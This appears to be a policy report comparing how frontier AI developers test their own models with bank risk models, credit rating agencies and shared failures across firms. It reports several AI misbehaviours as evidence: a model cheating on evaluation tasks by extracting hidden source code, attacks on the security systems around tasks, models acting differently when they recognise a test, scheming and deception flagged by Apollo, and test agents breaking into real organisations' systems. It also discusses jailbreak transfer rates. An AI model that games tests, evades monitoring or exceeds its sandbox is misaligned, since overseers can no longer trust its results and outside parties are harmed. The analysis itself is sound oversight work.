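Regulators eventually limited how much a bank could lower its capital requirement by using its own models. Under a rule called the output floor, the bank's risk-weighted assets, the total of its assets after adjusting each for risk, must be at least 72.5% of the figure from the regulators' standard method. If the standard method gives €100 billion, the bank must hold capital against at least €72.5 billion, even if its own models give a lower figure. Disagreement over where to set the floor delayed the final agreement by a year, according to Euromoney's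 *Banks breathe a little sigh of relief as Basel III is completed*. The Basel Committee (2025) reported that the floor was in effect in around 80% of member jurisdictions by October 2025.

The floor would not catch every understatement of risk, since one of the average size that Behn and colleagues found could fit within the 27.5% allowance. It does limit the damage, but only because regulators have a second measurement that the bank does not control. Frontier AI has no equivalent measurement. The closest candidate, training compute, misses capable small models such as o1-mini, and Mehta's proposed safety buffers are still at the design stage.

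### How a developer judges its own model

Laws in California and Europe require large developers to have a safety framework, but let the developers set most of the thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main levels, High and Critical. OpenAI says it will not deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI's own leaders, recommends which safeguards to require.

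GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model qualifies if it can find unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and write working attacks on them without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. These definitions leave OpenAI to decide how many systems are "many" and which ones are "hardened".

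On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its model Astra had Critical cyber capabilities. It paused internal work with the model wherever that work did not yet meet stricter security rules. Astra then got a perfect score on a test of writing attacks for known flaws, but it might have seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. While taking it, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Working with experts, Astra also broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of an operating system from an ordinary user's account.

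OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced the Critical designation on September 1 and concluded that the company's safeguards were good enough for release. These included training Astra to refuse more harmful requests, automatic monitoring that can stop a task, and restricted access to the most advanced cyber capabilities. On OpenAI's set of jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which leaves about one in twelve for the other safeguards to catch. OpenAI itself made both the initial "cannot rule out" judgement and the judgement, 25 days later, that Astra was safe enough.

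Anthropic made a similar decision three weeks later. It classifies a model as CB-1 if the model has dangerous capabilities relating to known chemical or biological weapons, and as CB-2 if those capabilities extend to new ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 placed the model at CB-1 but not CB-2, so the company used the biological safeguards it already applied to other models. It reached this classification mainly because Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept that model below CB-2. If Anthropic had been wrong about Mythos 5.1, it would probably have been wrong about Opus 5.5 as well.

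Anthropic had also changed the wording of CB-2 that year. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that the old version covered help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", while the new one covers models that could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but a model that could help such a team without replacing its experts might meet only the old definition. Anthropic ruled out CB-2 for Opus 5.5 partly because the model's weaknesses limited how far it could replace scarce experts. A developer can also change the consequences of reaching a threshold, as Anthropic did in February when it dropped its pledge to pause development if safeguards fell behind.

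Developers thus control several decisions that banks did not.

| Decision | Large bank under Basel II | Frontier AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure, and the threshold | International agreement and national law | Mostly the developer |
| The measurement | The bank | The developer, sometimes with outside testers |
| Whether the measurement is acceptable | The national supervisor | The developer |
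| What follows from the result | A fixed capital formula | Safeguards that the developer chooses |
| Later check against events | Loan defaults and trading losses | Incidents, if they happen and become known |

The last row may matter most. Some borrowers default every year, so Behn and colleagues could show that the banks' estimates were too low. If Anthropic wrongly concludes that a model can't help design a new weapon, the error may go unnoticed until someone uses the model to design one.

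### How fragile the measurements are

Even a developer that isn't trying to flatter its model may struggle to measure it. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. The test uses more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*).

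Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, but the estimate depended heavily on whether they were counted that way.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
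| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

Each treatment has some merit, because a model that cheats has not shown whether it can do the task, and finding the loophole may itself take skill. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol fell short of OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. The conclusion may well be right, but METR, an outside tester, had to rely partly on OpenAI's own measurements to reach it.

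When tests become too easy, developers have to rely more on opinion. According to *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critique on an online forum, Anthropic's judgement of how autonomously Claude Opus 4.6 could work rested mainly on an internal survey of 16 people. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic also had an outside test by METR (2026), but METR had access for only ten business days, looked mainly at AI research, and did not set out to verify whether the model met any threshold in Anthropic's policies. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

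Some models also behave differently, usually better, when they recognise a test. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported that the share of cases in which a model mentioned being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% during one OpenAI training run. The share in which it recognised a test may be higher, because a model can do so without mentioning it. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's admission that this model could often distinguish tests from real use even when it did not mention the difference. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes. Banks did not have this problem when they assessed their loans, because a borrower does not become less likely to default during the assessment.

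These difficulties make a test that finds a dangerous capability much more trustworthy than one that finds none. If a model breaks into a protected browser, even a clumsy test has shown that it can, whereas a model that fails might have succeeded with a better prompt, better tools or another month of testing. OpenAI's finding that Astra is Critical is therefore stronger than Anthropic's finding that Opus 5.5 is not CB-2, even though each company tested its own model.

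### What a clean test can rule out

Another OpenAI test measured whether models would attack the security systems around a task when the task was very hard or impossible. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of the tests that simulated the original benchmark, while Astra never tried. That is a large improvement, but OpenAI's announcement does not give the number of runs, so it is unclear how much the result proves.

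Suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction *p* of runs, and each run is independent of the others. The chance of seeing no misbehaviour in *n* runs is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

If the failure rate *p* is 1%, the chance of *n* = 300 clean runs in a row is 0.99^300, or about 5%. At the usual 95% confidence level, 300 clean runs therefore rule out failure rates above roughly 1%, but not lower ones. As a rule of thumb, the highest failure rate consistent with a clean record is about 3 divided by the number of runs. To rule out a rate above one in a million, a developer would need about three million clean runs.

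A 1% failure rate would be intolerable for a system in heavy use. The actions that Anthropic blocked among its internal agents were much rarer, about one in 47,000, and a test of 300 runs would miss a behaviour that rare more than 99% of the time. Yet the agents did so much work that they attempted thousands of these actions in a month, though some were probably harmless. The trader's position has the same problem. With a 0.5% chance of loss each time, it would get through 300 trials without a loss about 22% of the time, and its owner might reasonably think it safe.

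More test runs help only if they resemble real use and differ enough from one another. Testing 300 variations of one prompt gives much less information than testing 300 unrelated situations. If a model behaves well because it detects that it is being tested, even three million runs without a failure are weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Monitoring models during real use avoids some of these problems, but it finds failures only after they have begun.

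### Do developers deserve credit for publishing bad results?

Developers can fairly reply that they publish unflattering findings, which banks rarely did before 2008. The Swiss bank UBS did explain to shareholders in April 2008 how it had misjudged its mortgage risk, but by then it had written off more than $30 billion. OpenAI published Sol's 56% and told METR about incidents in which the model had misbehaved inside the company. Anthropic disclosed that Opus 5.5, tested as an agent without its production safeguards, refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Anthropic also became less certain about its alignment assessment after models misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations, and it now describes the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models as "low" instead of "very low".

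METR considers such disclosures reassuring because if OpenAI's monitoring catches a model cheating and hiding the evidence, it would probably also catch something worse, such as a model systematically seeking power. METR added that it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Less than three months later, OpenAI reported that Astra misbehaved much less. Better training is a natural explanation, and OpenAI describes a good deal of it, but a model that had become better at recognising tests could produce the same figures. METR thinks telling these explanations apart would take deep access to a developer's internal systems.

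Developers' incentives also differ from those of banks. A bank gained nothing by describing its loans as risky. An AI company that announces a model with unprecedented hacking ability is advertising the product as well as disclosing a danger, so it has less reason to understate what the model can do. The designation still hurt OpenAI by delaying parts of Astra's development and release. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the new safeguards may also interrupt customers' legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. A company is more tempted to grade itself generously when it measures how well its model behaves or how well its safeguards work, because good results let it sell the model.

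A company can publish its results and still misread them. One forum critique, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, argues that Anthropic's reassurance sometimes goes further than its evidence, though it does not claim the model was unsafe. Outsiders can make that criticism only because Anthropic publishes so much, which is an advantage over the banks of 2006. Publishing this much makes deliberate concealment less likely, but it helps much less with errors the developer has not noticed. The German banks' estimates were furthest off where the banks had the most to gain, and no comparable study of AI developers exists yet.

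## Outside checkers paid by the firms they check

An outside checker can correct a firm's underestimate of its own risk if the checker can disagree without serious consequences for itself. Before 2008, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, the three agencies that rated mortgage securities, depended on the banks that chose and paid them. Frontier AI developers also have some power over their outside testers, though so far much less depends on the test results than depended on the ratings.

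### How a security got its rating

Suppose a bank buys $100 million of risky loans and sells claims on the payments in layers, called tranches. Losses fall on the bottom tranche first. If the top tranche is $70 million, its owners lose nothing until the loans have lost more than $30 million, so it can be much safer than the loans. A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) worked this way, often with tranches of earlier mortgage securities in place of loans. A rating agency estimated how often the assets would default, how much investors would then recover, and how strongly the assets would tend to default at the same time. It used these estimates to simulate the pool's losses and work out how large the top tranche could be and still merit AAA, the highest grade.

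Griffin and Tang (2009) explain in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* that banks had a good deal of influence over the ratings they received. The agencies gave them free use of the rating software, so a bank often knew the probable rating before it asked for one. It could argue with the analysts about their assumptions or redesign the deal. If they still disagreed, the bank could pay a small fee to break the contract and try another agency. An agency that refused to change its rating therefore risked losing most of its fee, which could reach $135,000 for a mortgage security and $750,000 for a CDO.

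Investors paid for ratings until the 1970s, when the agencies began charging issuers, partly because photocopiers let investors copy ratings they hadn't paid for. Charging issuers has the advantage that everyone can see the ratings for free, including investors who can't afford their own analysis. It seems to have worked tolerably for ordinary company bonds, since no single company brought in much of an agency's revenue. But a few investment banks arranged most of the mortgage securities, so each of them could take a lot of business away from an agency at once.

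### How wrong the ratings were

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011), known as the Levin-Coburn report, blamed the way credit rating agencies were paid for a "race to the bottom" in standards. According to the subcommittee's summary, *Senate Investigations Subcommittee Releases Levin-Coburn Report On the Financial Crisis* (2011), the agencies eventually cut to junk more than 90% of the AAA ratings they had given to mortgage securities in 2006 and 2007. They downgraded all 75 of the AAA securities that the lender Long Beach had issued in 2006.

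Mass downgrades don't prove bias, because a bad enough housing crash could also have forced agencies to downgrade ratings they had given honestly. S&P's president, Deven Sharma, made roughly this defence to Congress in October 2008. He said that almost nobody had anticipated the collapse, and that the SEC had found no evidence that S&P had compromised its standards to please issuers.

Griffin and Tang's data make that defence hard to accept, at least for CDOs. They obtained one big agency's records on 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007, and compared the size of the AAA tranche under the agency's own model with the size the agency approved. Of the adjustments, 84% were upward, and the average adjustment added 12.1% of the deal to the AAA tranche. The additions were largest in the fifth of deals with the smallest AAA tranches under the model. For those deals, the average AAA tranche rose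 from 42.6% of the deal under the model to 69.4% as approved, which reduced the cushion protecting AAA investors from 57.4% of the deal to 30.6%.

Analysts can have good reasons to overrule a model, such as an experienced manager or an insurance policy on the deal, but Griffin and Tang found that these didn't explain the additions. CDOs with larger additions also suffered worse downgrades later, which suggests that the analysts' judgement made the ratings less accurate. The agency had also relaxed its standard. Before April 2007, more than nine in ten AAA tranches met only its default limit for AA, the next grade down. With both problems corrected, the average AAA tranche would have received BBB, the lowest investment-grade letter rating. Griffin and Tang put the resulting overvaluation at about $86 billion across the sample. They could not observe why the analysts made any particular addition,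 but the pattern is consistent with the agency giving banks the tranche sizes they wanted.

### How regulation multiplied the damage

Many American rules used credit ratings to measure safety. The capital a bank had to hold depended partly on the ratings of its investments, and some pension funds could not hold anything below investment grade, as the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee heard in 2010. A high rating was therefore valuable even to a buyer who doubted it, because it let the buyer own a higher-yielding security without holding extra capital. Sceptical customers usually discourage inflated ratings, but these rules removed much of that check. Congress had also barred the SEC from overseeing the substance of the rating agencies' models.

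The same rules made the correction more violent by forcing many owners to sell at the same time, though the mortgage losses would have emerged anyway. When Moody's and S&P began their mass downgrades in July 2007, banks, pension funds and insurers had to sell securities that had lost investment-grade status, and few others wanted to buy. *The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech, 2010) counted 36,346 downgrades in 2007 and 2008 of tranches rated by Moody's. The Senate subcommittee thought the July downgrades did perhaps more than any other single event to trigger the crisis.

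### What reform changed

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required federal agencies to remove ratings from their rules and created an office at the SEC to inspect the rating agencies. The Senate had also voted for a board that would assign a rating agency to each new security, so that issuers could no longer choose their own. The final law replaced this proposal with a study, and the SEC never adopted it. Issuers still choose and pay for most ratings.

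State insurance rules also still use ratings to set capital requirements, and the problem has returned in a new form. In 2017 the state regulators' association proposed new capital charges that were harsher for some life insurers than for others. The hardest-hit insurers turned to private letter ratings, which an agency shows only to the investor who pays for them. *Market Knows Best* (Drexler and Polacek, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, reports that life insurers' holdings of bonds with such ratings grew tenfold, to $478 billion in 2025. Investment-grade bonds with private ratings defaulted more often than those with public ratings, by a margin equivalent to rating a BBB bond as A.

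Investors paid for these ratings, and earlier research had generally found investor-paid ratings more cautious. The likely explanation is that the insurers wanted high grades, which reduced the capital they had to hold. Changing who pays is therefore not enough if a regulation rewards the payer for a good result. The size of the problem is in dispute. The rating agency KBRA rejects a similar finding by Columbia researchers, according to Insurance Business' *KBRA disputes findings of Columbia private-credit risk paper*. Since January 2026 the regulators' association has been able to challenge private ratings it considers unreasonable.

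### Who tests frontier models from outside

Frontier AI has few outside testers. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) estimate that the specialist non-profits and government institutes have a few hundred full-time staff in total. The largest is CAISI's British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), with over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. METR and Apollo Research each had fewer than about 50 people. Redwood Research, another non-profit, studies how to keep untrustworthy models under control. Companies such as Irregular and Gray Swan sell tests of a model's hacking ability or safeguards.

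Taxpayers fund the two government institutes. METR relies mainly on donations and has said that it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, though they give it free access. Most other testers rely on both donations and payments from developers. So developers pay for only part of the checking, whereas issuers paid for nearly all credit ratings.

Developers have more influence over testers through access than through payment. Most testers use a model through the same interface as any customer, and few get it more than a few weeks before release. Brundage and colleagues reported that, as of January 2026, the deepest outside tests had included a model's written reasoning, versions with fewer safeguards, some internal documents and a single staff interview. METR got more access that spring, when four developers gave it their best internal models. A developer may also change the model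 halfway through a test without telling the testers, or refuse to promise that it won't train future models on the test questions.

Private contracts govern what a tester may publish, and outsiders rarely see the terms. Google DeepMind often mentions outside testers without naming them. A reader of a developer's safety report therefore can't always tell whether a tester was satisfied or had found something its contract barred it from disclosing. A developer without a formal veto could still decline to work with the tester again, and Brundage and colleagues warn that this may lead testers to soften their conclusions.

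No outside tester is publicly known to have stopped a release. The closest case was in 2025, when Apollo Research advised against deploying an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 because it schemed and deceived so often in tests. Anthropic published that advice in the model's system card. It released a later version after concluding that further training had dealt with most of the problem, and it alone decided whether that fix was good enough.

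### The new audit arrangements

Brundage and colleagues propose to replace these tests with audits of whole companies, including their security, their internal use of models and how they make safety decisions. They define four levels of assurance, the lowest of which, AAL-1, matches the best current practice, such as METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of its models sabotaging its work. At AAL-2, their near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors would see more confidential information and rely less on the company's statements. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do this.

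The paper also proposes a public body to supervise the auditors, standard contracts that stop developers from shopping for a lenient one, and waiting periods before staff move between auditors and developers. Accounting shows why such rules might be needed. In the year before it collapsed, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so a strict audit would have endangered both fees. Several of the paper's authors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that would do or shape AI audits. They have an interest in the proposal, though they also know better than most how little testers get to see.

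Illinois has gone furthest in law. Its SB 315, enacted in July 2026, requires each large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires such an audit. The auditor must have technical expertise in frontier model safety and may see unredacted versions of the documents the developer publishes. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, the developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* adds that the developer must publish a "high-level summary" within 30 days of receiving the report.

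Under the fee rule, a developer can't pay more for a pass than for a fail. But it can still hire a different auditor the following year, so an auditor with only two or three possible clients would have a reason to be lenient. The scope of the audit may be a bigger weakness. According to DLA Piper (2026), the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the part of the law about safety frameworks. Since developers largely write their own frameworks, a developer that promised little could get a clean audit for a dangerous model. The auditor might still catch a company breaking its promises, and the audit report must include recommendations.

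California chose a voluntary scheme. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney announced that under SB 813, which takes effect in January 2027, a state agency will oversee "independent verification organizations" that assess AI systems. According to CIO Dive, a companion law, AB 1405, sets up a public register of AI auditors with standards for independence. Approving the auditors should make it harder for a developer to use an incompetent one, but a developer that expects a bad result can stay out of the scheme.

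On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, the Indian news agency ANI reported. An embedded evaluator could notice changes between releases that a few days of testing before launch would miss. The voluntary White House accord provides for an external auditor at each company that signed.

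| Arrangement | Who chooses the checker | Who pays | Who sees the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit ratings before 2008 | Issuer | Issuer | Everyone sees the grade |
| Illinois SB 315, audits from 2028 | Developer | Developer | Developer sees the report; the public sees a summary |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405, from 2027 | Developer, if it takes part | Presumably the developer | Depends on the scheme's rules |
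| Embedded evaluators | Developer decides whom to admit | No legal rule | No legal rule |
| White House accord's auditor | No legal rule | No legal rule | No legal rule |

As of December 2026, no American state has a law in force requiring outside audits of frontier developers. The European code of practice requires its signatories to obtain independent evaluations unless they can't find a qualified evaluator.

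### When a good audit becomes valuable

The parallel with rating agencies is weak at present, because a favourable evaluation gives a developer very little. An AAA rating determined who could buy a security and how much capital they needed. A bank or hospital can buy a model without a favourable report from METR, and a developer can release one without it. Outside testers have also published findings that a developer is unlikely to have ordered, such as METR's account of GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating. METR and Redwood later published reports on the Hugging Face attack, according to *Fortune* in August 2026. These publications are encouraging but selective evidence, since the public can't see the findings that contracts kept private.

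The pressure will probably grow as audits become compulsory. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the start date gives auditors about a year and a half to build the expertise the law needs. If too few are ready, developers will have to hire whoever is available. Brundage and colleagues also want governments to require audits from the AI companies they buy from, and insurers to offer better terms for audited models. Both measures would spread auditing quickly, but they would also give customers a reason to want a pass whether or not they believed it, as the banks and life insurers wanted high ratings. Their paper recognises part of this danger, warning that extra demand could encourage auditors to "churn out" poor work.

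Its suggested remedies include paying auditors through insurers, a regulator's fund or an industry levy, but it doesn't recommend any of them yet because it lacks evidence. Insurers have money at stake if an audit is wrong, but so did the life insurers who bought inflated ratings. The evidence for a central fund is stronger. In Gujarat, India, factories used to hire and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported emissions just under the legal limit. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, describes an experiment that assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common pool and rechecked their work at random. These auditors reported far more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution.

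A state could assign and pay AI auditors in much the same way, and would have only a handful of large developers to cover. Rechecking the auditors' work would be harder than measuring a chimney a second time, because two competent testers may honestly disagree about what a model can do. Illinois has until 2028 to change how auditors are assigned and paid, before they and the developers settle into the current arrangement.

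## Weaknesses shared across firms

An auditor who checks one company at a time can do the job well and still miss a weakness that the company shares with its competitors. In 2007, examiners judged each big bank's mortgage holdings separately. But the banks had similar holdings and had lent to one another, so falling house prices hurt almost all of them at once.

### How sound banks fail together

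Banks can fail together because they own similar assets, or because one bank's failure damages the next. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) quotes a definition of systemic risk by the legal scholar Steven Schwarcz that covers only the second case, a chain of losses.

Loans between banks create the simplest chain of failures. Suppose a bank has $100 of assets, including a $6 loan to another bank, and $95 of debt, leaving $5 of capital. If the borrower collapses and repays nothing, the lender is insolvent, and its own creditors may lose money too.

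Banks can also damage each other just by selling assets. If the same bank's assets fall in value by 1%, it has $99 of assets and $4 of capital, so its assets go from 20 times its capital to nearly 25 times. To get back to 20, it must sell $19 of assets, about a fifth of its total. If other banks hold the same assets and respond the same way, their sales push the price down further and force another round of selling, which economists call a fire sale.

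Firms can share a weakness without knowing that they resemble one another. In one week of August 2007, several hedge funds that used computer models to choose shares lost heavily, even though the American stock market rose slightly. In *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo argued that at least one large fund had probably sold its holdings quickly, which moved prices against other funds whose models had picked much the same shares.

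### The price of a wrong correlation

If five firms each have a 10% chance of failing and their failures are independent, the chance that all five fail is 0.1^5, or 1 in 100,000. If their failures are perfectly correlated, so that either all five fail or none do, the chance is 1 in 10.

A modest correlation is enough to do most of the damage. Suppose that one year in ten is bad, and that each firm has a 55% chance of failing in a bad year and a 5% chance in any other. Each firm's overall risk is still 10%, because 0.1 × 0.55 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.10. The correlation between any two firms is only 0.25. Yet the chance that all five fail is

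0.1 × 0.55^5 + 0.9 × 0.05^5 ≈ 0.005

or about once in 200 trials, 500 times as often as if they were independent. An examiner could measure the 10% correctly at every firm and never notice the difference.

The top tranche of a CDO was a bet on this number, since its owners lost money only if many of the underlying securities defaulted together. A common pricing model, based on work that David Li published in 2000, gave each borrower *i* a score

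*X*ᵢ = √*ρ* × *M* + √(1 − *ρ*) × *Z*ᵢ

where *M* is the state of the economy, *Z*ᵢ is the borrower's own luck, and both follow a bell curve. The borrower defaults if the score falls below a cut-off. When *ρ* is 0 the economy doesn't matter and defaults are independent. When *ρ* is 1 nothing else matters, and similar borrowers all default together.

Analysts had little evidence for choosing the correlation *ρ*, because their data contained no steep nationwide fall in house prices. Gary Witt, a former manager at Moody's, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that the agency lacked a good model for the correlations between mortgage securities and had made them up.

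### Connections that nobody measures

Frontier AI developers don't lend to one another as banks do, so the connections between them lie elsewhere. Mehta lists these channels:

- shared base architectures and checkpoints (saved versions of a model)
- overlapping training data
- common computing and cloud providers
- shared tests, and shared frameworks for building agents
- common outside software tools
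- staff who move between companies

Under Mehta's proposal, a government coordinator would watch for signs of correlation, such as the same type of jailbreak working on models from two or more developers within one reporting period. The coordinator would also watch for several developers crossing a dangerous-capability threshold at about the same time, though steady progress across the industry could cause that without any shared weakness.

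Mehta admits that the necessary measurements do not yet exist, and that banking needed decades of regulatory reporting before anyone could measure how interconnected the largest banks were. AI supervisors are therefore in roughly the same position as the CDO analysts, without good data for estimating a correlation, *ρ*, that matters a great deal. The published evidence covers only parts of the list, and its quality varies.

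### Models that make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models from different companies make different mistakes. It gave results for 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, and compared each pair of models on the questions both got wrong. Each question had three wrong answers, so two models choosing among them at random would pick the same one a third of the time. The average pair did so 60% of the time. In a larger collection of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

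Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. Accurate models also made more similar mistakes than weak ones, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and a model from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on more than 99.8% of the questions that both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

Some of this agreement is less worrying than it looks. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so people taking the test separately would also choose the same wrong answer more often than chance. Some answers in the key are also wrong. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024) estimates that about 6.5% of the questions in the set behind the 60% figure contain errors. When the key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer count as making the same mistake, which inflates agreement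 most among the accurate models.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tests a majority vote among 15 models. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. The vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, below the best single model's 90.5%. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and erred independently, their majority vote would be right over 99% of the time. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote did not always select it. A bank that checked one model's work with several others would therefore get less protection than it might expect.

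The same similarity can affect people who deal with many firms. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If employers ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. The 20% figure measures how much the models agree, not how often they are wrong, since 20 perfect recruiters would also turn down the same people.

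Attackers can exploit similarities between models. In 2023, Zou, Wang and colleagues developed attacks on small open models and then tried them on commercial models whose workings they could not inspect (*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*). The attacks worked 66% of the time on Google's PaLM 2 but about 2% of the time on Anthropic's Claude 2. In a public competition described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025), participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 AI agents to break their rules. About 3% succeeded, and successful attacks often worked on other models. Developers have since replaced the 2023 models and most of those in the competition, so these rates can't be applied to current systems. The gap between 66% and 2% does suggest that an attack that transfers between companies' models won't necessarily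 work on all of them.

### Suppliers in common

Frontier developers depend on a few suppliers. Nvidia designs most of their chips, although Google designs its own. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures nearly all the advanced ones. Losing TSMC would severely slow the industry's growth, but existing chips would keep running, so developers and their customers would have some time to adapt.

A cloud or network failure can cut off several AI firms' services at once, without warning. On November 18, 2025, a faulty file at Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for about a fifth of all websites, made both ChatGPT and Claude unreachable for many users. A business that paid for both as a precaution could have lost access to both for several hours.

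The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024 gives a better idea of how much a shared supplier's mistake can cost. The security company sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including machines at airlines, hospitals and banks. The analytics company Parametrix put the direct cost to the largest American companies at $5.4 billion. That is less than a five-hundredth of the $3 trillion needed for a 2008-scale failure, even though the crashes spread across sectors within hours.

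### One tester and four developers

The best evidence of a weakness shared through a supplier comes from testing. Irregular, a Tel Aviv company, sells hacking tests, and investors valued it at $450 million in 2025, according to the technology news site ComplexDiscovery. During Irregular's tests in 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all broke into the systems of outside organisations.

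Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes one of the tests, in which a model had to help a malicious employee steal data from a medium-sized company's database. Irregular's engineers invented a name for the company without noticing that it matched a real internet domain. The model was supposed to attack a simulated network, but the test environment was connected to the internet. In a handful of runs, models belonging to several of Irregular's customers attacked the real domain. Incidents were hard to find because they occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of Irregular's advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps.

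Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company searched 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, and found six in which Claude had entered the systems of three organisations. Anthropic notified Irregular on July 27. OpenAI (2026) says Irregular notified it two days later that an OpenAI model had exploited a real website, again because a fictional name matched a real domain.

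Meta disclosed a similar case in August. Google disclosed on September 18 that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May. Republic World's *Google Gemini Hacked 3 Companies in Cybersecurity Test* reports that the model guessed a password in one case and found credentials in a public repository in the other two.

Irregular says that all four companies' disclosures concern the same issue, which came from "a single evaluation scenario". Anthropic's account contradicts the claim of a single scenario. Its three incidents each arose in a different scenario, and only one involved the unlucky company name. In September Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January, which it had missed because its first review left out a set of test sessions (Reuters' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*). Irregular had built that test too, according to Stan's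 *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (2026).

The accounts are mostly consistent if the "issue" is the open internet connection. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all blame a fault in the test environment for the connection, which is good evidence of a common cause. The evidence about how it happened is weaker. An outside expert told The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader". Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, has blamed human error and time pressure (Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*). Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete these evaluations.

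Irregular had no part in two other incidents that summer.

| Developer whose model acted | Who ran the test | How the model reached the internet |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, four incidents | Irregular | Connection left open by mistake |
| OpenAI, one website | Irregular | Connection left open by mistake |
| Meta, one outside service | Irregular | Connection left open by mistake |
| Google, three companies | Irregular | Connection left open by mistake |
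| OpenAI, Hugging Face | OpenAI | Agents exploited an unknown software flaw |
| OpenAI and one other developer | UK AISI | Tester allowed access on purpose |

UK AISI gave its agents internet access so they could work as a real attacker would, but some acted against real people and services outside the test. AISI paused its riskiest tests and resumed most of its work around the start of October, after adding tighter controls and live monitoring, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). METR (2026) made an initial scan of its own evaluations and found no evidence that agents had hacked anyone.

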